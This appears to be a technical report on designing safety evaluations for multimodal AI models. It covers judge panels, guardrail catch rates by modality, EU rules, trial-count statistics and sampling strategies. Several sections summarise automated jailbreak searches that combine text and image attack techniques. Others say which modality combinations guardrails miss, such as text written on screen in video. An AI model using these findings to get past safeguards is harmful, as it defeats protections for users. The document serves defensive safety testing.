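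The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the prompts correctly on a single try, but their average fell to 85.8% when Kelly and colleagues required consistent success across repeated tries and variants. Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of all wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped far less with visual perception than with text and symbols. These figures probably overstate how often models misread ordinary pictures, because Kelly and colleagues started only from questions that at least one model had got wrong.

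*HumanSightBench* (2026) ran eight models three times on 2,876 visual questions and found 461 (16%) that no model solved in any run. It later added GPT-6 Astra, which ranked first outright in 11 of 21 visual abilities but trailed Qwen-3.8-Max on colour perception. A high overall score therefore doesn't guarantee that a model will detect the detail that makes a particular picture dangerous.

One check per item can also miss random lapses. Suppose the model reads each picture correctly 90% of the time, independently on every try. It will pass the check on 90% of the pictures, then misread a tenth of those when given the real request. The check reliably removes only the pictures that the model consistently misreads. *One Run Is Not Enough* (2026), a study of data-science tasks, repeated each prompt about 100 times and found patterns of instability that single runs miss. Repeats are also useful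 in safety tests, because a request that produces a harmful answer one time in 50 will usually look safe on a single try.

### Judges and the worst combination

The judges must be able to assess whatever the model produces. A judge that reads only a transcript can't hear a threatening tone of voice or see a generated picture. Human judges can do both, but they take time. The three experts who judged the videos for *Multi2AV-Safety* needed 97,776 viewings in total, which would take more than 1,600 hours at one minute each.

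A panel of AI models takes less time, but it is much more accurate than a single judge only if its members make different mistakes. If five judges each err on 10% of responses, the majority is wrong less than 1% of the time when their errors are independent, but 10% of the time when they all err on the same responses.

Models seem to share visual mistakes. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026) analysed 8,573 failures by 24 models on visual reasoning tasks and attributed 53% of them to perception. On tasks that at least five models failed, a median of 80% of those models failed for the same reason. The models weren't acting as judges, but a panel of model judges could easily overlook the same detail in a picture.

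*Omni-SafetyBench* used a panel of five AI judges. Pan and colleagues compared the panel's majority votes with those of three people on 500 responses. The panel and the people agreed on 94.2% of the labels for comprehension and 89.6% for harm. The published precision and F1 score imply that the panel caught about 89% of the responses that people considered harmful. Pan and colleagues examined 39 disagreements about harm and attributed 24 to borderline severity, ten to cultural context and five to clear errors by the AI judges. A more precise definition of harm might therefore help more than better judges.

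The published results should include the failure rate for every combination and put the worst one beside the average. In the revised *Omni-SafetyBench* results, only two of the 11 models had an average Safety-score below 0.50, but eight scored below 0.50 on their worst variation. Gemini 2.5 Flash, for example, averaged 0.59 but scored 0.37 on noisy speech with text, so the average overstates its safety for a customer who always uses that combination.

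### Guardrails by modality

The developer should run the tests with and without the product's guardrails. Results without them show what happens when an attacker gets past the guardrails or another company uses the model without any. Results with them are closer to what users experience, and the difference between the two sets of results shows how much of the product's safety depends on the guardrails.

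The largest comparison of guardrails for mixed inputs is *Omni-UBench*, which Wang and colleagues published in October 2026. It contains 183,977 samples from 37 sources. They tested 15 models, some built as guardrails and others general-purpose models with instructions to label inputs as safe or unsafe. These are the shares of unsafe inputs that the models caught in the part of the benchmark that compares modalities:

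| Input | Average of all models | MiMo-V2.5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | OmniGuard-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 86% | 89% | 92% | 86% |
| Audio | 90% | 89% | 93% | 95% |
| Image | 89% | 96% | 95% | 93% |
| Video | 42% | 65% | 31% | 26% |
| Text, audio | 87% | 93% | 96% | 86% |
| Text, image | 83% | 90% | 95% | 44% |
| Text, video | 76% | 79% | 86% | 53% |
| Text, image, audio | 89% | 94% | 98% | 90% |
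| Text, video, audio | 93% | 92% | 96% | 87% |

Inputs with three modalities were no harder for the guardrails than text alone. The clear weakness was video alone. The true average for video is probably below 42%, because two models that caught at least 98% of the unsafe videos also labelled about half of a set of blank videos unsafe. Without those two, the average is 31%. The video averages also exclude two other models that have no video results.

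The rate for text, video and audio together is probably high because the *Omni-SafetyBench* items repeat the key phrase, so a guardrail that misses it in the video can still detect it in the speech.

The result for video also depends on the rendering. OmniGuard-7B had an F1 score of 0.85 on a collection of harmful footage but caught only 26% of the unsafe videos in the table, which display a written request a few words at a time. It seems to recognise harmful scenes but miss harmful writing on the screen. Testing only one of these renderings would give a misleading impression of how well it handles video.

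Guardrails also had trouble with compositional harm. The 15 models caught an average of 39% of the examples that include the library photo. GuardReasoner-Omni-7B caught the most, 73%, but in separate tests it flagged 37% of harmless recordings and 47% of harmless videos. Gemini 2.5 Flash caught nearly as many (71%) and flagged 3% of the recordings and 14% of the videos. OmniGuard-7B caught only 8%.

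Wang and colleagues also paired harmless pictures with harmless instructions whose wording is common in jailbreaks, such as a request to list the steps of the activity shown. On average, the models flagged 46% of these pairs. OmniGuard-7B flagged only 3%, but as the table shows, it also missed more than half of the harmful text-image pairs. A developer needs both rates to tell whether a guardrail is discerning or just lenient.

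Some protection carries over to modalities that a guardrail wasn't trained on. After Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-Omni and MiniCPM-o 4.5 as guardrails without any video, the share of unsafe videos caught rose from 13% to 46% for Qwen3-Omni and from 15% to 51% for MiniCPM-o 4.5. But both models also raised more false alarms on the tests with blank inputs and suspicious wording.

Zhu and colleagues, who developed OmniGuard, tested transfer by leaving one modality at a time out of its training. These are its F1 scores, in percent:

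| Tested on | Modality included in training | Modality left out |
|---|---|---|
| Text | 88.1 | 84.7 |
| Image | 78.3 | 76.8 |
| Video | 78.9 | 76.6 |
| Audio | 64.6 | 65.1 |

With audio included, the average drops from 77.5 to 75.8, less than two points. The averages that Zhu and colleagues report, 81.8 and 79.4, leave out audio. The small drop is encouraging for a developer who adds a modality, but the 26% for writing in videos came from a guardrail that had trained on video, so success on one set of videos may not carry over even to another.

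The lower scores for audio don't prove that audio is harder, because F1 also depends on the share of harmful items in a test. OmniGuard-7B made mistakes more often on spoken requests than on written ones from the same collection (89.2% accuracy against 92.4%), yet its F1 score was higher on the spoken ones (87.8 against 78.6). These figures are compatible only if at most 22% of the written items were harmful, compared with at least 39% of the spoken ones. The share of harmful inputs caught and the share of harmless inputs flagged are therefore better measures for comparing channels.

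### What European rules require

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is a voluntary way for developers to meet their obligations under the AI Act. According to the European Commission, its safety chapter concerns only the small number of providers of the most advanced models. The chairs who led the drafting assumed there would be five to 15 such providers. The Commission's power to enforce the underlying rules was due to begin on 2 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

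The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* commits companies that sign the Code to evaluations "in the modalities relevant to the systemic risk". Four risks always count as systemic: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of human control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. A developer could reasonably argue that speech matters more for manipulation than for cyberattacks, and test accordingly. The Code doesn't require developers to test the same requests in every combination of modalities, or to report separate results for each combination.

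Under the Code, companies must update their safety report when they have reasonable grounds to believe that their case for the model's safety no longer holds, so adding a modality doesn't automatically trigger a new evaluation. One example of such grounds is a material change in the model's capabilities, perhaps from further training or access to more tools. The examples don't include a new modality, but the Code elsewhere lists the ability to process several modalities as a capability that may create systemic risk. A company that adds audio to a text model would therefore have to consider whether the change is material. If it is, the company must complete a full risk assessment before releasing the new version, though it can reuse any earlier results that still apply.

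Some of the Code's requirements match parts of the full evaluation. Companies must test whether their safeguards withstand attacks, and must give evaluators access to the version of the model with the fewest safeguards. Evaluators must be at least as good at drawing out dangerous abilities as the people who might misuse the model, which addresses the problem of weak test attackers. The Code also suggests at least 20 working days for most evaluations, though a company could spend that long and still test only a few combinations.

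The AI Act requires part of the table of inputs and outputs. Annex XII, available on the European Commission's AI Act service desk, lists what developers must tell companies that build products on their models, including the modality, format and maximum size of inputs and outputs. A list of modalities is a useful start, but it doesn't show which combinations the developer has tested.

### Multiplying out the cost

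The number of responses in an evaluation is a product of five factors:

responses = combinations × requests × renderings × attack attempts × repeats.

Judging adds to the cost of every response. If a response costs c, each of j judges costs g, and a share h of responses goes to human reviewers at a cost of r each, then

total cost = responses × (c + j × g + h × r).

*Omni-SafetyBench* is a modest example because it has one attempt, one turn and no repeats. Its 24 variations already include both combinations and renderings:

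| Step | Calculation | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Test items | 972 requests × 24 variations | 23,328 |
| Responses from 11 models | 23,328 × 11 | 256,608 |
| Responses including comprehension checks | 256,608 × 2 | 513,216 |
| AI judgments | 513,216 × 5 judges | 2,566,080 |
| Human reviews of harm | 256,608 × 11.6% | about 30,000 |

The number of AI judgments is based on each judge labeling harm and refusal together. Labeling them separately would bring the total to 3.8 million. People review a label whenever the judges split three to two, which happened for 11.6% of harm labels, 9.2% of refusal labels and 8.3% of comprehension labels. That makes about 75,000 labels to review. At one minute each, one person working 40 hours a week would need about 31 weeks.

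An evaluation with the missing parts would be much larger. Suppose a developer tests one model on 1,000 requests in all 15 combinations, with an average of three renderings, ten attack attempts and three repeats. That makes 1.35 million responses, or 2.7 million if the developer runs every test both with and without guardrails. If each response costs one cent, each of five AI judgments costs a tenth of a cent, and people review 11.6% of responses at one dollar each, the responses cost $27,000, the AI judges $13,500 and the human reviewers $313,200. These prices are invented, but they illustrate why better agreement between judges can save more than cheaper responses. If half as many responses needed human review, the developer would save $156,600.

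Pictures, sound and video also make each response more expensive if the price depends on the amount of input. If Google's Gemma 4 models use one token for every 40 milliseconds of sound, a ten-second recording takes 250 tokens, compared with perhaps 20 for the same request in writing. Ten seconds of video with sound, at one picture per second and the maximum of 1,120 tokens per picture, could take 11,450 tokens, more than 500 times as many as the written request.

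Conversations add to the computation because the model usually has to process earlier messages again at every turn. For five messages of equal length, it processes 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 5 = 15 message lengths instead of five, not counting its own replies. Storing the results of earlier processing can reduce this repeated work.

### How many trials a claim needs

The number of requests depends on the claim that the developer wants to make. If a model fails with probability p, it passes n independent trials with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. To be 95% confident that the failure rate is below p after seeing no failures, the tester needs

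(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p).

For a limit of 0.1%, this gives 2,995 trials. The number is approximately 3/p, where p is the limit. If the tester sees one failure, the same claim requires about 4,740 trials in total, provided the plan allowed for one failure from the start.

A claim about several combinations needs more trials for each one. Suppose the true failure rate is exactly 0.1% in all 15 combinations, so that the claim is false for each of them. Each test of 2,995 trials has a 5% chance of seeing no failures anyway. If the tests are independent, the chance that at least one of the 15 wrongly passes is 54%. To keep the chance of any false claim at 5% or less, the tester can divide the 5% by the number of combinations, which is called a Bonferroni correction. The formula then gives these numbers of trials per combination, all without a failure:

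| Limit on the failure rate | One combination | Each of 15 | Each of 45 | Each of 225 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 299 | 568 | 677 | 837 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 5,701 | 6,799 | 8,408 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 57,035 | 68,021 | 84,115 |

For a limit of 0.1%, the totals are about 86,000 trials for 15 input combinations, 306,000 for the 45 routes of Gemini 4 Live and 1.9 million for the 225 routes of a model with four input and four output modalities. Going from 15 combinations to 225 routes raises the number of trials for each one by less than half, but raises the total more than 20-fold. The correction for multiple comparisons adds far fewer trials than testing every combination separately does.

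A claim about the overall failure rate needs only 2,995 trials if they are a random sample of expected use. But only about 30 of those trials would test a combination that makes up 1% of use. If that combination fails 5% of the time, there is still a 21% chance that none of the 30 trials fails. The overall claim could still be true, because a 5% failure rate in 1% of use adds only 0.05 percentage points to the average.

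These formulas apply to independent trials, and repeats of the same request usually aren't independent. If each request is repeated k times and the repeats have results with correlation ρ, N responses count as roughly N / (1 + (k − 1)ρ) independent ones. For 300 requests with ten repeats each and a correlation of 0.5, the 3,000 responses count as about 545. With no failures, the upper limit on the failure rate would be about 0.55% instead of 0.1%. Repeats help find unstable answers, but the strength of a claim about new requests depends mainly on how many different requests the tester tried.

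*Omni-SafetyBench* has 972 different requests per variation. Even if a model understood all of them and gave no harmful answers, the result would only support an upper limit on the rate of harmful answers of 0.31% for one variation, or 0.63% if the limit had to hold for all 24 variations at once. These limits would apply only to requests like those in the benchmark, which aren't a random sample of what people ask.

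Measuring an interaction can take thousands of requests even when failures are common. In the earlier bakery example, the interaction between picture and recording was +0.61. Its standard error is the square root of 99.4/n, where n is the number of independent requests in each of the four conditions. A tester would need about 2,100 requests per condition to have an 80% chance of detecting the interaction at the usual 5% threshold. With 972 per condition, the 95% confidence interval would be about ±0.63, so an estimate of +0.61 would not rule out zero. Using the same requests in all four conditions may reduce the number needed.

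These limits weaken further when judges miss harmful answers. If judges catch 89% of harmful answers, a limit of 0.1% on detected failures becomes about 0.11% on all failures. If they catch only half, which is plausible for compositional harm in pictures and sound, the limit becomes 0.2%. Judges can also mistake safe answers for harmful ones. A judge that does this 1% of the time will report about 30 failures in 3,000 trials of a model that never failed, so people would have to check every reported failure before the developer could claim there were no real ones.

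How low the failure rate must be depends on the threat model. A rate of 0.1% per attempt may be acceptable for a customer who asks once, but someone who makes 1,000 independent attempts would have a 63% chance of getting the recipe. To keep that chance below 5%, the failure rate per attempt must be at most about 0.005%. Supporting a claim that the rate is that low would take about 58,400 trials without a failure for a single combination.

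## Sampling strategies that make the evaluation affordable

Testers can reduce these numbers by choosing which inputs to test. Every selection method relies on an assumption about where failures occur, and misses failures when that assumption is wrong.

### Covering arrays

Software testers have a similar problem, since a device with 20 settings and ten values for each has 10²⁰ configurations. Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo (2004), in *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing*, studied how many settings must have particular values at once to trigger a fault. They analysed 329 error reports from a NASA data system and compared them with earlier studies. In 109 recalls of medical devices, testing every pair of settings would have detected 97% of the flaws, and the most complex flaw needed four conditions. In a web browser and a web server, one or two conditions triggered more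 than 70% of the failures, and no failure needed more than six.

NIST's *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance* calls this pattern the interaction rule. If no fault needs more than t factors to trigger it, testers only have to include every combination of values of any t factors. A set of tests that does this, called a covering array, can be small because each test covers many pairs or triples at once. For the device with 20 settings, Kuhn and colleagues mention a tool that covers every pair of values in 180 tests.

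Suppose that each of four modalities in a message to the bakery's assistant can be absent, harmless or risky. That gives 3⁴ = 81 combinations, one of which is empty. There are six pairs of modalities with nine pairs of values each, or 54 in total. One test covers six of these, so at least nine tests are necessary, and nine are enough:

| Test | Text | Image | Audio | Video |
|---|---|---|---|---|
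| 1 | Absent | Absent | Absent | Harmless |
| 2 | Absent | Harmless | Harmless | Absent |
| 3 | Absent | Risky | Risky | Risky |
| 4 | Harmless | Absent | Harmless | Risky |
| 5 | Harmless | Harmless | Risky | Harmless |
| 6 | Harmless | Risky | Absent | Absent |
| 7 | Risky | Absent | Risky | Absent |
| 8 | Risky | Harmless | Absent | Risky |
| 9 | Risky | Risky | Harmless | Harmless |

Each of the nine possible pairs appears exactly once in any two columns. Covering every triple takes 27 tests, because there are 108 triples of values and each test covers four. Covering every combination of all four modalities takes 81. The method therefore saves most when there are many more factors, such as language, voice and rendering.

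Each row needs hundreds of requests because a model may fail on only 3% of them, whereas ordinary software usually gives the same result every time and needs only one run per row. With 20,000 requests, a tester could send about 2,200 for each of the nine rows, or 250 for each combination if they tested all 80 non-empty ones.

A covering array can also hide a failure. Test 3 is the only row with both a risky picture and a risky recording, but it also has a risky video. If the video makes the assistant refuse, the tester won't discover that it would have given away the recipe for the picture and recording alone. This is plausible, because openly harmful images made some models more cautious in earlier experiments.

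No one has tested whether the interaction rule holds for harmful answers from any-to-any models. NIST (2024) lists several publications on combinatorial methods for machine learning, and *ASTRAL* (2025) proposes using combinatorial testing to choose a representative set of unsafe text prompts. But choosing prompts this way doesn't show how many factors cause a failure.

The closest test measures wrong answers rather than harmful ones. *M³-Test* (Wan and Wang, 2026) tested four open models on 1,500 questions about photos. It changed the photos in five ways, such as blurring, and the questions in five ways, such as adding typing errors. Each change had four strengths, so pairing a photo change with a question change gave 400 combinations per question. The study then looked for vulnerable questions, which a model answered correctly after every change made alone but not after every combination.

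For the two Qwen models, covering arrays of 25 tests found an average of 53% and 57% of the vulnerable questions. Random sets of 25 found 43% and 44%, and testing the strongest changes first found 65% and 68%. On all four models, the strongest-first order beat the best of 64 arrays. Wan and Wang explain that failures tended to occur at particular values of all four factors (the two types of change and their strengths), so covering pairs wasn't enough. An array is still a reasonable way to spread tests over many factors, but there is no basis yet for treating it as nearly exhaustive.

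### Predicting large combinations from small ones

A tester can also run only the tests that change one or two factors and predict the results of the others. Arif, Hartung and colleagues (2026) tried this in *TestifAI* on five image and language classifiers. They used three types of change with six levels each, including no change, which gave 216 settings. They ran the 91 settings with at most two changes, trained a statistical model on the results, and used it to predict the 125 that combined all three. The method needed 60–80% fewer runs. Its error in estimated accuracy was below 7% overall but reached 11 percentage points for the most severe combinations.

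With four modalities that are either present or absent, this approach would reduce testing by less, only a third, because the tester would run four single modalities and six pairs to predict the remaining five combinations. The prediction also fails if three modalities interact in a way that no pair reveals. An error of several percentage points may be acceptable when predicting a classifier's accuracy, but it is far too large when predicting a failure rate of one in 1,000.

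Part of the saving comes from stopping a test early, once results hardly change from one batch of 100 inputs to the next. This rule is also unsuitable for rare failures. A model that fails once in 1,000 requests will usually produce several perfect batches in a row, so testing would stop before a failure appeared.

### Reusing the same requests

In a paired design, the tester sends the same requests through every channel. Some requests are harder to refuse than others, and pairing keeps the tester from mistaking that variation for a difference between channels.

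For example, suppose the assistant gives away the recipe for 10% of typed requests and 15% of requests in pictures. If each channel gets its own requests, the number needed per channel for an 80% chance of detecting this difference, at the usual 5% threshold, is about

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²,

or 680 requests per channel and 1,360 responses in total. If both channels get the same requests, only those with different results matter. With d as the share of such requests, the number becomes

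n = 7.85 × [d − (p₁ − p₂)²] / (p₁ − p₂)².

If 8% of requests fail in both channels, 2% only as text and 7% only as pictures, then d, the share that fail in exactly one channel, is 9%. The tester needs about 275 requests, or 550 responses, which is 60% fewer than without pairing. If failures in the two channels are unrelated, d rises to 22% and pairing doesn't reduce the number of responses needed.

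Pairing can also reveal failures that don't show up in average failure rates. In an example by Wan and Wang, a model gets four requests. Changing the picture breaks the third and fourth, and changing the text breaks the second and fourth. If both changes together break the second and fourth, the combination causes no new failures. If they break the first and fourth, the failure rate is still 50%, but the first request fails only when the changes are combined. A tester who used different requests for each condition couldn't distinguish these cases.

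As with repeated trials, however, sending 300 requests in 15 combinations supports a claim about new requests little better than 300 responses would.

### Spending more on the worst combinations

Testing every combination equally wastes trials on those that are clearly not the worst. In a two-stage design, the tester first screens each combination with perhaps 100 requests, then uses the remaining trials on those with the most failures.

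With a bandit rule, the tester makes this decision again after every batch. In one simple version, the tester calculates a 95% confidence interval for each combination's failure rate and sends the next batch to the one with the highest upper limit. If one combination has failed five times in 100 trials and another once in 20, both have an observed rate of 5%. But their upper limits are about 11% and 25%, so the second gets the next batch. More trials narrow its interval, and eventually another combination has the highest upper limit.

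This works best if a weak combination shows signs of weakness early. One that fails on 1% of requests has a 37% chance of not failing in its first 100 trials. The bandit rule may return to it later, but a tester who drops every combination without early failures won't test it again.

Adaptive testing also exaggerates the worst result. Suppose all 15 combinations have a true failure rate of 5% and the tester tries each one 200 times. The highest of the 15 observed rates will be about 7.8% on average, just by chance. To avoid this bias, the tester should use new requests to retest the combination that looked worst, and report only the new results.

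The overall average also needs correcting, because the test oversamples weak combinations. Li, Hays and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, weight each result by the input's probability in expected use divided by its probability in the test. If a combination makes up 2% of use but 20% of the trials, each of its failures counts as a tenth of a failure. The tester must know both probabilities and give every input that users might send some chance of being tested.

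Li and colleagues' main result is a rule for deciding when to stop testing. The usual formulas assume that the number of trials is fixed in advance, so a tester who keeps checking the results and stops at a favourable moment will be overconfident. The new rule puts an upper limit on the chance that the next trial will reveal a new kind of failure, and the limit remains valid however often the tester checks it. In simulations with 4,961 recorded coding sessions and 538 kinds of failure, it took an average of 3,045 sessions to bring the limit below 10%. When an AI judge labelled most of the sessions, one version of the method needed only 896 fully reliable labels, but 8,943 sessions in total.

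Developers can use results from other models to decide which tests to run first. Wan and Wang ranked the 400 combined changes by how often they had caused failures in three other models. The first 25 tests in this order found about 80% of the vulnerable questions in each Qwen model. The first ten found about 70%, compared with 30% for the first ten in the strongest-first order. Screening a new model on 300 questions would take 10,000 to 13,000 calls, but collecting the other models' results from scratch would take 327,000 to 420,000. The method therefore mainly suits developers who already have those results.

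It may work less well for modalities than for blur and typing errors, because the weakest variation in *Omni-SafetyBench* differed between models.

### Searching in text first

Text takes fewer resources to search for failures than any other modality, and many written attacks also work in speech. A tester can look for failures in text, convert the successful attacks into other modalities, and check which ones still work. This finds many failures in the other modalities without a full search of each, but it misses those that never occur in text. To look for those, the tester also needs to convert and test a random sample of the inputs that failed to break the model in text.

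Suppose the bakery tries 10,000 typed requests and finds 200 that reveal the recipe. Spoken versions of these 200 succeed 160 times. The bakery also converts a random 600 of the other 9,800 requests to speech, and six of them (1%) succeed. This suggests that about 98 of the 9,800 would succeed in speech, so the text search found roughly 62% of the spoken failures, with a 95% interval from about 43% to 82%. The random sample revealed that the text search had missed some failures, and the bakery needed 800 spoken trials instead of 10,000.

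*A Multimodal Automatic Redteaming Evaluation based on Atomic Jailbreak Strategy Decoupling and Combination* (Zhao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence about how much a text search can find. It tests an automated attack that combines text and image techniques. On 50 harmful requests to GPT-5, the attack succeeded for 94% with text techniques alone, 24% with image techniques alone and 100% with both. But in the image-only version, the typed part still stated the harmful purpose, which a filter could easily catch. The 24% therefore probably understates the risk from images. The study also didn't convert successful text attacks into pictures.

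A text search would miss some attacks, such as the one in JALMBench that worked on Gemini 2.0 only in speech.

### Automated search over recombined elements

Automated search looks for failures without testing every combination. Zhao and colleagues sorted 30 known techniques into six groups of five, three groups for text and three for images. A planning model picks one technique from each group, which allows 5⁶ = 15,625 combinations. Other models then write the text and create the image, and the search continues until it succeeds or reaches ten attempts.

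Across 350 requests and five models, the average attack success rate was 95.5%. GPT-5 gave a harmful answer to 97.7% of the requests, after an average of 1.9 attempts each. That is about 665 attempts, so the search can't have tried more than 5% of the possible combinations on GPT-5. It found failures quickly but didn't show how they are distributed across the combinations. The attempt count also excludes the work of planning each attack and generating its text and picture.

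Mehrabi, Albiero and colleagues (2026), in *FERRET*, built a search that also invents its own requests. It starts from a description of forbidden content, writes an opening message, and develops it into a three-turn conversation that can include pictures. It remembers which openings worked and uses them as examples for new ones. They generated 3,900 conversations per method for each target model, or 11,700 responses from the target:

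| Target | Success with a fixed goal | Success with FERRET | Diversity with a fixed goal | Diversity with FERRET |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Maverick | 18.1% | 21.7% | 0.226 | 0.252 |
| Claude Haiku | 13.8% | 15.3% | 0.221 | 0.250 |
| GPT-4o | 15.2% | 18.7% | 0.217 | 0.254 |

Diversity here measures how much the attacks differ, so FERRET found more failures without just repeating one attack. When it learned only from past successes, its success rate on Llama Maverick rose to 33.0%, but Mehrabi and colleagues don't report diversity for that version. A search that copies its successes may raise its success rate by finding the same weakness repeatedly, which adds little coverage.

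The choice of judge also affected the results. Human experts found violations in 27.4% of a sample of 1,000 conversations, while the automated judge found them in 21.7% of the full set. For single messages, the human figure was 6% and the automated judge's was 13.7%. Conversations therefore produced violations far more often than single messages by the human ratings, but the difference was much smaller by the automated judge's ratings.

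A search's success rate depends on the attacker's strength and the number of attempts, so it doesn't estimate how often users will see failures. Both searches also cover only text and images. Adding sound and video would enlarge the space to be searched, and neither study measured how the cost would change.

### Forecasting rare failures

Random testing can directly reveal a failure that occurs once in 100,000 requests only if the tester sends a very large number of them. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) try to predict such failures from smaller samples. They measure the probability, however small, that each request will produce a harmful answer. Then they examine how the highest of these probabilities grows with the number of requests.

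They found that −ln(−ln p) for the most dangerous requests tends to rise in a straight line with the logarithm of the number of requests, so each tenfold increase in requests multiplies −ln p by the same factor. Suppose the most dangerous of 100 requests to the bakery's assistant typically reveals the recipe 0.1% of the time, and the most dangerous of 1,000 does so 1% of the time. The tenfold increase has multiplied −ln p by two-thirds, from 6.9 to 4.6. Extending the line gives a forecast of 4.6% for the most dangerous of 10,000 requests and 13% for the most dangerous of 100,000.

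Jones and colleagues fitted the line to the ten highest values in samples of 100 to 1,000 requests and compared its forecasts with results for up to 90,000 requests. For requests about dangerous substances, the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true maximum 72% of the time, but the average error was a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have been wrong by several orders of magnitude. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical model.

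Most of these tests measured the probability of one specified harmful answer, which a tester can calculate quickly with access to the model's word probabilities. Without that access, the tester has to sample many answers. Jones and colleagues used at least 100 per request, so testing even 100 requests this way takes at least 10,000 answers for one combination of modalities.

The same forecasts can help a tester choose which model to use as the attacker. Jones and colleagues compared a strong model with a cheaper one that could write 10 to 100 times as many requests for the same cost. Their forecasts picked the better option 63% of the time, or 79% when the results differed by more than a factor of 100. Always choosing the same option would have been right at most 54% of the time.

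The method assumes that future requests come from the same distribution as the sample, so it doesn't cover attackers who adapt to the model's answers. A forecast from typed requests also wouldn't apply to speech without further evidence, because the most dangerous spoken requests might be of a kind missing from the typed sample.

### Shrinking benchmarks

Testers can also save trials by dropping test items that reveal little. Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory*, apply a method from educational testing to six text safety benchmarks. It models the probability that a model responds safely to an item as

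P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b))),

where θ is the model's overall safety, b is the item's difficulty and a is how sharply the item separates safer models from less safe ones. The item's information is a²P(1 − P). This is highest when the outcome is a coin toss, and about 25 times lower when the model responds safely 99% of the time.

Choosing the most informative items for each model cut the number of trials by at least 80% on every benchmark where the method met its accuracy target, and by 99.9% on one benchmark of 5,694 items. Using a fixed subset for all models cut it by 80% to 99.8%. The target was a rank correlation above 0.90 with the full benchmark, so these results show that the method can usually put models in the right order. Failure rates can't be inferred from that order, because three models with rates of 0.1%, 1% and 2% have the same order as three with rates of 10%, 20% and 30%.

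The method also discards items on which nearly all earlier models agree. This is risky for a new kind of model. A request that every older model handled safely doesn't help rank them, but a model that has just gained audio input might fail on it. *Beyond One-Size-Fits-All* (2025) found that fixed subsets can misjudge a new model that behaves differently from the older ones. Adapting the subset to each model, using about 20 to 40 items, reduced the average error in estimated accuracy by 31%.

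### When an attacker chooses the combination

Any of these samples can have a low average failure rate even if one combination fails often. If the overall failure rate is at most L and a combination makes up a share w of the sample, its own rate can be as high as L/w. With an overall limit of 0.1%, a combination that makes up 1% of the sample could fail 10% of the time, and an attacker can use that combination every time.

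Wan and Wang measured a large gap of this kind. Among questions that the Qwen models answered correctly after each change was applied alone, only about 0.5% and 0.4% of the tests with combined changes failed, but 29% and 26% of the questions failed under at least one of the 400 combined changes. Someone who could choose the change could therefore make the models fail on more than a quarter of these questions. Even among the questions that also passed all 25 tests at maximum strength, 14% and 11% failed under another combined change.

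Search has the opposite limitation. A successful attack proves that the worst case is at least that bad, but a failed search doesn't rule out a worse case. A tester therefore needs both random samples and searches, and should report their results separately.

### A plan for 20,000 trials

Suppose a developer can afford 20,000 responses from one model that accepts all four modalities and answers in text. Comprehension checks count towards the total, but judging has its own budget. The developer could divide the trials like this:

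| Step | Calculation | Trials |
|---|---|---|
| Compare all combinations on the same harmful requests | 200 requests × 16 versions | 3,200 |
| Check that the model understood them | 200 requests × 16 versions | 3,200 |
| Measure unnecessary refusals | 100 harmless requests × 15 combinations | 1,500 |
| Search for failures in text | 3,000 automated attempts | 3,000 |
| Convert successful text attacks | 120 attacks × 15 combinations | 1,800 |
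| Convert a random sample of unsuccessful ones | 1,500 attempts, one random combination each | 1,500 |
| Vary other factors | 200 requests × 9 rows of a covering array | 1,800 |
| Follow a bandit rule | 20 batches of 100 | 2,000 |
| Retest the two worst combinations | 1,000 new requests × 2 | 2,000 |

The sixteenth version in the first step is the all-text version of each split request. With 200 requests, the paired comparison can usually detect a difference of about six percentage points, assuming paired results differ as often as in the earlier example. If a combination produces no failures, its failure rate is probably below 2.8%, a limit calculated to hold for all 15 combinations at once.

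The developer also repeats each successful text attack as text, because some will have worked only by luck. The random sample of unsuccessful attacks provides about 107 trials in each of the 14 other combinations. If none succeeds, the average success rate of such attacks across those combinations is probably below 0.2%, but the rate for any single combination could still be almost 3%. If many succeed, the text search is missing important weaknesses, and the developer should move the remaining trials to searches in other channels.

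The earlier nine-row array also works for four other factors with three values each, such as language, picture rendering, voice and style of persuasion. The developer can apply the array to the combination that looks weakest after the first steps. Each value gets 600 trials because it appears in three rows.

Only the last step gives a fair estimate of the failure rate for the combinations that looked worst. If one of them fails on 10% of the new requests, the margin of error is about 1.9 percentage points.

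The plan leaves out long conversations, which were much more effective than single messages in MUSE. The developer could replace the 3,000 text attempts with 1,000 three-turn conversations, but converting the successful ones into other modalities would take three times as many trials.

A developer who mainly wants to show that failure rates are low should split the 20,000 trials equally, which gives each of the 15 combinations 1,333 different requests. If no trial fails, the developer can say with 95% confidence that every combination's failure rate on such requests is below about 0.43%. The plan in the table can't support a claim that strong, but it is more likely to find failures and show what causes them.
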